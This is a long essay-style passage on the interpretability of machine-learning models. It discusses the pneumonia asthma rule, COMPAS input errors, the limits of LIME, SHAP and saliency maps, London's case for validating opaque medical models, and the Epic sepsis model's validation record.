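The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range. The records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because zero meant both "normal" and "not measured". This coding would not hurt the model's score on test patients whose records used it too. But a hospital that entered a real heart rate of 80 would get a prediction from a model trained on no patients with that recorded rate.

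### Why no test score could flag the rule

The asthma rule made predictions more accurate for patients in the test set because they had received the same kind of care as those in the training set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma die when hospitals treat them aggressively, and that 250 would die if doctors sent them home. A model that gives these patients an average risk of 6% will match the test data, while one that gives them 25% will predict 250 deaths where only 60 occurred and score worse on any reasonable measure of its probabilities.

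Calculating a separate score for asthma patients would not help, because the misleading model is the accurate one in that group. Nor would external validation at a hospital that also sends asthma patients to intensive care. The difficulty is that the data and the decision concern different probabilities:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{usual care}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{treatment at home})$$

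The test set records outcomes under the care patients received, but triage depends on their risk if sent home. Caruana points out that an insurance company forecasting its costs would want the probability under the care patients usually receive, so the asthma rule would improve its forecasts. To estimate the risk of sending patients home, researchers would need data on similar patients whom doctors had sent home. Sending asthma patients home at random to collect such data would usually be unethical.

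### Was opacity really the problem?

Defenders of opaque models can object that this case has little to do with readability. The mistake was to use records of outcomes under usual care to decide who needs care. That mistake affects predictions for many patients, because doctors adjust treatment for all kinds of conditions. A team that asked which decisions its data could support would have rejected the triage plan without looking inside any model. It could still have used the neural network for a suitable purpose, such as finding groups of patients who often die despite standard treatment and might need more. On this view, developers should test a model for a particular decision and use it only for that. Readable models may even make matters worse, because people who see a plausible association may assume it is causal and act on it.

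Much of this objection is right. Caruana agrees that the asthma rule is neither right nor wrong until someone decides what to use the model for. The objection also exposes a weakness in the proposed repair. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but the data don't show what the correct value is, and scores on the old test set can't show whether the edited model is better for triage. The other terms also still reflect usual care. For example, the age curve jumps at 86, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may be because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Correcting the asthma term probably makes the model safer, but the model is still untested as a guide to which patients can go home.

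The objection is less convincing as an account of how people discover such problems. The 1990s team knew what it wanted the model for and had doctors at its meetings, yet it noticed the problem because of a readable rule. Even after the researchers understood the asthma pattern and suspected there were others, they did not identify the similar patterns for chest pain and lung disease. Those were found about two decades later with an additive model. Careful thought about the data could have prevented the mistake, but in practice the team needed something to prompt that thought.

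Fuller treatment records probably would not have taught even a simple model that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. If nearly all asthma patients went to intensive care, there would be few others to learn from. Those few would probably be the mildest cases, so they might also have low death rates. Treatment records would help only if enough similar patients had received different care.

### Wrong records and a wrong answer on a form

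Reading a model can also reveal errors in the data, as it did in the New York manhole project. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

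*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool from a project whose model ranked tens of thousands of manholes in Manhattan by risk. The tool gathered the records on any one manhole into a "report card". Previously, studying a single manhole took several days and still left gaps. The cards helped the team remove outliers and falsely predictive inputs. This benefit did not depend entirely on having a readable model, since the cards showed each manhole's data and a team could make similar ones for an opaque model's ranking.

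A wrong input can matter even when the model works as its designers intended. *Code of Silence* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler in Washington Monthly, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison since he was sixteen. In July 2016 a New York parole board refused to release him and cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Question 19 on the COMPAS form asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and a prison employee had answered yes, although Rodríguez had had no infractions for ten years.

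Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but not how much it affected his score, because the COMPAS formula is secret. So he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers differed from his only on question 19. Another man's answer to that question was changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (Wexler, The New York Times, 2017) argues that Rodríguez couldn't persuade anyone to correct the error because he didn't have the weights. But secrecy was only one obstacle. Wexler reports in Washington Monthly that the employee's office agreed in writing that the answer should change, yet the prison never issued a new score. The score also wasn't decisive by itself, since the board granted him parole in January 2017 with the same high score. Still, the formula would have let him show the effect of the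 error immediately.

Such errors may be common. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, 73% of forms would contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). Many of these errors would make little difference to the result, but Rodríguez could not tell from a good average score on a test set whether his own form contained an error that mattered.

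Rudin thinks COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if its formula were public. Even if a model were too complex to read, a prison could let people correct an answer and rerun the calculation. That would have shown Rodríguez the effect of question 19 without revealing the formula, though he would still have needed to know which answer to challenge.

### Limits of readable models

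People are most likely to notice a pattern that contradicts what they already believe. The asthma rule stood out because it had the wrong sign. If treatment had only reduced the apparent danger of asthma from very high to slightly above average, the term would have been positive, as doctors expected. They might well have accepted it, even though the model would still have badly underestimated the risk of sending those patients home.

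Size also limits what reading a model can reveal. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, too many to go through in their paper, so they looked at three patients and listed the six terms that most raised each one's predicted risk. Such a list can help a doctor understand a particular prediction, but it is a poor way to search for unknown errors because it would leave out a misleading term that lowers the predicted risk.

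Correlated inputs create a subtler problem, which Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, set out mathematically. Suppose that some function of one input, $h_1(x_1)$, is nearly equal to a function of another, $h_2(x_2)$, for everyone in the data. Then for any number $\Delta$,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) \approx \big[f_1(x_1) + \Delta h_1(x_1)\big] + \big[f_2(x_2) - \Delta h_2(x_2)\big]$$

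so the model can shift part of one curve into the other with almost no effect on its predictions. For example, suppose every asthma patient wheezed and nobody else did. A model could then subtract 0.4 for asthma and nothing for wheezing, or 0.2 for each, or it could subtract 1.0 for asthma and add 0.6 for wheezing. All three versions would get the same score. An expert who set the asthma term to zero in the second version would remove only half of the misleading effect.

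This probably also explains why Caruana warns against deleting asthma from the data before training. Other inputs, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect, and a reader would be less likely to recognise it there. He recommends keeping such variables and editing their terms after training.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the ambiguity with artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs. A model that used those three had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced one of the three with a closely related input, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The two models had different curves despite their nearly equal errors, which is an example of the Rashomon effect. Someone who saw only one of the models would miss this, and Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models to compare.

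Individual curves can also be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves from explainable boosting machines and NODE-GAM, a neural version of the additive model, are often too irregular for people to check against what they know about a subject. He proposes a model that adds up a few terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over one pair of inputs. With 15 terms, its typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was 66, compared with 100 for an explainable boosting machine that didn't use pairs of inputs and 49 for one that did. On California house prices, its error was 27% higher than the boosting machine's with pairs.

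Koike supports his argument about readability with example plots but doesn't test whether people understand his model better. Irregular curves may also contain useful information. Caruana and colleagues found that smoother curves were less accurate on the pneumonia data and missed details such as the jumps in risk with age. They thought the jump at 67 might be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance, but the one at 86 could be an artefact. The curve alone doesn't show which jumps are real, so they suggested retraining the model on other samples of patients to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

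## Can explaining an opaque model replace using a readable one?

A hospital that wants the accuracy of an opaque model can use one and run a separate program to explain its outputs. If those explanations were reliable, the hospital would have little reason to give up accuracy for a model that doctors can read. The two most common methods, LIME and SHAP, summarise a single prediction as a list of inputs with a number beside each.

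### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used it to explain why a classifier labelled a message as being about atheism. The program makes thousands of copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a small linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

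$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the opaque classifier, $z$ is an altered copy of the message $x$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the number of words in $g$ small. The user sees those words and their weights in $g$. For a photograph, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. But the list depends on which random copies the program makes, and on someone's choice of how many words to keep and how fast the weights fall with distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Such a list also can't express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tone, no set of patches will explain the label.

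SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The share of input $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\big]$$

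$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $f_S(x)$ is the average prediction for cases that match $x$ on the inputs in $S$. The bracket is therefore the change in the average prediction when we learn input $i$ after the inputs in $S$. The fraction in front makes $\phi_i$ the average of this change over every order in which we could learn the inputs.

Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from two yes-or-no inputs, missed payments and debt, and the four possible combinations are equally common among applicants.

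| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 4% | 8% |
| Missed payments | 12% | 40% |

The average prediction is 16%, and an applicant with missed payments and high debt has a predicted risk of 40%. Learning about the missed payments first raises the expected risk from 16% to 26% (the average of 12% and 40%), a change of 10 points. Learning about them after the debt raises it from 24% to 40%, a change of 16 points. The Shapley value for missed payments is the average of these changes, 13 points. The same calculation for debt gives changes of 8 and 14 points, so its Shapley value is 11 points. The average prediction plus the two Shapley values equals the applicant's predicted risk (16 + 13 + 11 = 40).

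An applicant who reads that debt added 11 points might expect paying it off to reduce the risk to 29%, but the model would give 12%. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares high debt with unknown debt, while the applicant wants to compare high debt with low debt. The four-cell table also makes it obvious that these inputs raise the risk mainly in combination, which two numbers can't show.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all of these. But a division that is consistent in this way does not necessarily describe how the model calculates. Calculating Shapley values exactly can also be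 impractical (the pneumonia model's 46 inputs have about 70 trillion subsets), so programs often rely on samples or simplifying assumptions.

Correlated inputs cause another problem. Suppose that half of applicants have both missed payments and high debt, and the other half have neither. The model uses only missed payments, predicting 40% for applicants who have them and 4% for the rest. Learning either fact reveals the other, so the formula gives each input 9 points, even though the model does not use debt. Lundberg and Lee's approximation treats inputs as independent and gives 18 points to missed payments and none to debt, which describes this model better. But it runs the model on applicants with missed payments and low debt, who do not exist. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* warns that such cases can make explanations misleading,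 because the model had little or no training data like them.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful. An explanation that always matched the model would be a readable version of it, so people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model 10% of the time. She concludes that nobody can then trust the explanation or the model.

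She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula using only those two could produce the same pattern. Race in ProPublica's model would then be like debt in the second lending example. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

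Her argument works well against presenting a readable model as a stand-in for the whole opaque one. It is weaker against partial explanations, which can be true without being complete. For example, the effect of question 19 on one prisoner's COMPAS score reveals little of the formula, but it is a fact about COMPAS that anyone able to run the program could check. A statement such as "debt added 11 points" is harder to check because it averages several comparisons, so no single rerun of the model produces it.

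Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. Each model used at most ten words from any one product review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but researchers can run this test only on models that people can already read, and a network with millions of weights may not behave as simply.

### Testing explanations without knowing the right answer

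To explain image models, developers often use saliency maps. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$, the rate at which the model's score changes as that pixel changes. Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

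A more basic problem is that some maps hardly depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learning should change. Gradient maps and a method called GradCAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps as before. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model.

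*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the sanity check depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and it highlighted the right object. The original result still shows that a plausible map may reveal nothing about the network, but not that the method fails on every task. Passing is also weak evidence, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

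Different explanation methods also give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

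Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes a model trained on 20 inputs of pure noise. SHAP gave several of them importance because the model used them. A method that measures how much each input helps on test data gave them none because they didn't help. A developer would want to know both results.

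Attempts to score faithfulness directly give mixed results, and the same method can be fairly informative on one dataset and much less so on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared the rankings from SHAP and LIME across many models of about equal accuracy, using a rank correlation that is about 0 for random explanations. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality.

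These scores can be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found that removing the three inputs ranked highest for a boosted-tree model shifted its predictions about as much as removing 82 inputs. This might mean that the explanation had correctly identified the only three inputs that mattered, or that the measure could not distinguish good rankings from bad ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithful" is not fully specified, and that researchers who agree on its general meaning still have to make substantive choices when they measure it. In the lending example, debt is worth 11 points when compared with unknown debt and 28 when compared with low debt.

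### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

One well-known experiment suggests that explaining an opaque model can replace using a readable one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

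This test was favourable to explanations because the snow was easy to see, the explanations highlighted it, and nearly half of the students had already thought of it. The study also had no comparison group that spent longer looking at the photographs without explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of young children. The networks learned these shortcuts so thoroughly that adding one to another image switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. The researchers compared explanations of these networks with explanations of networks that did not use the shortcuts. On images with a tag or stripes, several methods highlighted the shortcut, but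 they did less well with blur. On ordinary images, which a developer who did not suspect a problem might examine, the explanations did not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from the sound ones. Saliency maps could also highlight a tag that the network did not rely on.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three types of explanation. If the researchers had not warned participants about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation was effective for finding the faulty classifiers. If they had, only one type helped, and only for visible shortcuts. That type measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect a particular shortcut.

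By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because an explanation can expose a shortcut if someone applies it to the right images and recognises what it highlights. DeGrave and colleagues did both with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, but a developer can't count on doing so.

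### Fixing shortcuts is easier than finding them

Explanations have a better record once a developer knows what is wrong. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways of correcting image networks that rely on shortcuts. They used nine versions of five image collections, which included microscope slides of breast cancer and of ovarian follicles. Most versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the images in at least one class. In one version of the cancer slides, the shortcut was a colour difference between slides from two hospitals. The uncorrected network was 99% accurate on validation images with the same colour difference, but 55% accurate on test images in which colour did not help predict the diagnosis.

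The table averages their results over the nine versions. Accuracy here is the mean over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a network that uses only the shortcut gets about 50%.

| Method | Uses explanation techniques? | Needs labels for the shortcut? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 64.7% |
| DFR | No | Yes | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | No | Yes | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | Yes | 75.2% |
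| RR-ClArC | Yes | Yes | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Yes | No | 84.1% |

DFR retrains a network's last layer on a balanced sample, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the most errors. The two ClArC methods identify the shortcut in the network's internal representation and make the network less sensitive to it. CFKD alters each image until the network's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

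CFKD had the best accuracy in six of the nine versions, but some of its lead may come from the set-up. Bender helped develop CFKD. The researchers also used a second network in place of a human expert, and because that network was trained on data without the shortcut, it gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training data, against its developers' advice. CFKD made no difference on one version of the cancer slides, where DFR did best.

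Finding the shortcut was harder. Four of the methods need someone to label which images contain it, so Delzer and Bender tried to produce the labels by grouping similar saliency maps. This gave usable labels in only five of the nine versions. In one of those, the shortcut was the darkness of a watermark on photographs of faces, and only 6 of the 30 images in one group belonged there. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and adjusted the settings extensively. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done as well.

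The grouping did reveal two patterns the researchers had not planned. Some cancer slides, all in one class, had a black bar across them, and photographs of blond people had different background colours from those of dark-haired people. So explanations can draw attention to unexpected patterns, although in both cases the unplanned pattern obscured the one the researchers wanted to find.

### Do explanations or readable models help users?

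Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people understand it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The first group saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the second saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one opaque model (a random forest with or without SHAP values) and one readable model (a linear formula or a decision tree). They had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the input most important to the model overall.

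Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between opaque and readable models. For predicting the output, the p-value was 0.30 in both surveys, so a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two types were equally easy to predict. People in both surveys found the readable models more confusing. They did worst with the decision tree on the second task, because many chose whatever was at the top or bottom of the diagram. In the housing survey, the most popular answer among people who saw the tree got only 30 of 76 votes, while 75 of the 88 people who saw SHAP values agreed on one answer.

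These results undermine the assumption that a model is easy to understand because it belongs to a readable type, but they don't show that opaque models are equally understandable. Everyone saw a ranking of the inputs by overall importance, so even the random forest without SHAP came with a simple explanation. Some people misunderstood the second task, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants. Reading the pneumonia model helped people notice that it was wrong, which is a different task from predicting a typical output. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma rule also knew the subject well and spent far longer than the nine or ten minutes these surveys took.

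Evidence about actual decisions is less favourable to both approaches. Bell and colleagues cite a field study in which explanations made users more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. In related research, staff at an employment service preferred explanations that made no sense to them over having none. On readable models, Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors will catch errors just because it has given them a formula or a list of reasons. It would have to measure how often they accept wrong outputs with and without that information.

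### Explanations as a debugging tool

Many developers don't need an explanation to be exactly right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. If developers test each suspicion separately, as DeGrave and colleagues did, a misleading explanation wastes some time but doesn't determine their conclusions.

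The best evidence that explanations can expose flaws hidden by a test score comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of messages about atheism and Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages from the same online discussion groups, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57% accurate. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 89% on the original test but rose to 69% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by the original test score would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

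The researchers showed explanations of both classifiers to online workers who were not experts in machine learning, and most picked the better classifier. Most still did so when the explanations came from a cruder method than LIME, one that deletes influential words until the classifier's answer changes. In another experiment, workers marked words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds took about 11 minutes of work in total and improved accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This improvement is good evidence that the deletions helped, even if some explanations were unfaithful.

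The workers succeeded because the inputs were words, and anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. People should also be able to spot irrelevant inputs in tables with named columns. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, and that leak would stand out in a list of important inputs. For images, the evidence supports using explanations to check for a visible shortcut that someone already suspects and to help remove it. It does not support using them to prove that a model has no shortcuts or to tell a doctor which individual outputs are wrong.

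Repairing an opaque classifier is also less certain to work than editing a term in an additive model. When Ribeiro and colleagues considered removing the headers from the messages, they found that the classifier would instead use the names of frequent posters. Those names would not help on new web pages either, so the developer would have to retrain the classifier, explain it again and test it on data from another source.

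## Can testing alone justify relying on a model nobody understands?

Doctors can't reliably use explanations of an opaque model to identify which of its outputs are wrong, so a hospital might stop asking how the model works and judge it only by tests. Doctors already judge some drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

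### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has built a well-known defence of opaque medical models on examples like these. He begins with an ideal he traces to ancient Greece, that experts should be able to explain their decisions in terms of causes. Structural engineers come close to this ideal because they can use the loads and materials to explain why a bridge will hold, and other people can check the explanation. Critics who object that a neural network can't provide a justification for its diagnoses are holding it to the engineer's standard.

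London argues that doctors often can't meet a requirement to understand why their methods work. Engineers know most of the causes that matter to a bridge, but doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment helps. Many of their patients also differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors adjust treatments using experience they can't fully put into words. An opaque model that learns associations without any theory of the disease therefore resembles much of ordinary medicine.

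He adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers stopped one trial early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene were developing more cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than those who didn't.

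London concludes from this that careful testing should count for more than explanation wherever knowledge of causes is patchy. He writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that when people and machines do the same task, we should be ready to use whichever is more accurate and reliable. A less accurate model misses more sick patients or sends more healthy ones for needless tests. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless their readability brings benefits that make up for these errors.

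The argument matters most where readable models are less accurate, as with scans. Its historical examples show that an explanation can't replace a trial, but a hospital could still benefit from having both. The surgeons' mistake was acting on an untested theory, and a hospital can test a readable model as thoroughly as an opaque one.

London also asks for much more than a good score. He wants developers to state which decisions they have validated a model for, and to test it on several datasets and under conditions where it might fail. They should then compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. He also calls for independent testing, strict regulators and continuous monitoring.

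### Reliability without understanding

Philosophers have a more general theory that supports his conclusion. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. People with good eyesight can know there is a tree in front of them without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They listed four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

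- verification and validation, which check that the program calculates what its designers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes to the assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) and argue that opacity hinders knowledge less than many scholars believe.

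The theory requires more than a test score, which contributes only to validation. Some of the other sources it relies on are weaker for machine learning than for simulations. Programmers can check that a weather simulation correctly solves its equations, which physicists can examine. A network that reads X-rays is not built on such equations. Programmers can check that its training software runs as intended, but this is little evidence that the network has learned to recognise disease. The justification for relying on the network therefore depends mostly on validation and its record in use.

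Another defence of opaque models is that their critics apply a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and reasoning, and can invent reasons afterwards. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote them in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* and call the comparison with human opacity a powerful criticism of anyone who would ban opaque systems entirely. A doctor's account of a diagnosis may be no more faithful than a saliency map, yet patients accept it. London adds that psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes have argued for decades that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians at specific diagnostic and prediction tasks.

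This is a good reply to people who reject a model only because nobody can follow it. However, the algorithms in London's example were simple, so the example supports using formulas over intuition but doesn't show that the formulas need to be opaque. Doctors also differ from models. A patient can tell a doctor something new and ask whether it changes the diagnosis. Two doctors may make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch an error, while one flawed model may repeat the same error in hundreds of hospitals. These differences are reasons to test a widely used model more strictly than an individual doctor, though not necessarily reasons to require that anyone understand how it works.

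Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a model that doesn't discriminate, and that reading the model is only one way to get it. A lender can also check for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups of customers. This may be more useful than reading the formula, because a formula that doesn't include race can still treat racial groups differently. Krishnan's argument is a fair objection to demanding a readable model without saying why. It is less convincing when the goal is to find mistakes nobody suspects, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, since people can't design a test for a problem they haven't thought of.

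### From a test score to a randomised trial

When a company says that it has tested a model, it could mean any of several things.

| Kind of test | What the evaluators do | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Run the model on cases kept out of training | Whether it works on data from elsewhere |
| External validation | Run the finished model on data from other places or times | Whether it works on live records, before anyone knows the outcome |
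| Prospective study | Record its outputs for new patients and compare them with what happens later | Whether using it improves anyone's health |
| Randomised trial | Assign people by chance to care with or without the model | Whether the benefit lasts, or carries over to other places and versions |
| Monitoring in use | Track outputs and outcomes after adoption | What would have happened without the model |

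The comparison with drugs supports relying on randomised trials much more than relying on held-out scores. A drug trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't, so it can show that the treatment works even if nobody knows why. An F-score compares a model's outputs with labels without changing any patient's care, so it is closer to a promising laboratory result. London himself notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there. If regulators approved drugs on early results alone, patients would be taking many drugs that don't work. Someone who cites aspirin to defend an opaque model should therefore have a trial of the model.

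### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors need to recognise and treat it quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a proprietary logistic regression, so it was opaque because Epic kept it secret, not because it was complex. In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses boosted trees, so that version is also complex.

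The following AUCs come from Epic and from outside researchers.

| Version | Source of the figure | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Tufts Medicine, one score per hospital stay | 0.86 |
| 2 | Tufts Medicine, every prediction | 0.62 |
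| 2 | Tufts Medicine, every prediction, with repeat alerts muted | 0.53 |

The Michigan figure comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. It found 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

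Epic's higher figures depended on how it defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which vary between hospitals. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Its inputs included antibiotics, which looks like leakage, because a doctor who orders them may already suspect an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

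This case partly supports London's argument. Outside researchers found the problem by testing the model, without access to the formula. But they published their results three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. If Epic had published the formula, a doctor could have noticed the antibiotics among the inputs and objected before any hospital installed the model.

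But a poor AUC doesn't prove that a model is useless. From August to December 2019, researchers at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, ran a randomised study of Epic's alerts in an emergency department. According to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, they showed staff the alerts for 285 patients and silenced them for 313. Patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also had more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the differences in length of stay and hospital deaths were not statistically significant.

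The Cleveland and Michigan results are compatible. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the Cleveland study, told Contagion that a validation study measures how well the model does, while his tested whether a physician does better with it. The alerts in his study also went to pharmacists, who could help speed up treatment. But his study was small and limited to one department, so it doesn't show that the hundreds of other hospitals using the model got the same benefit.

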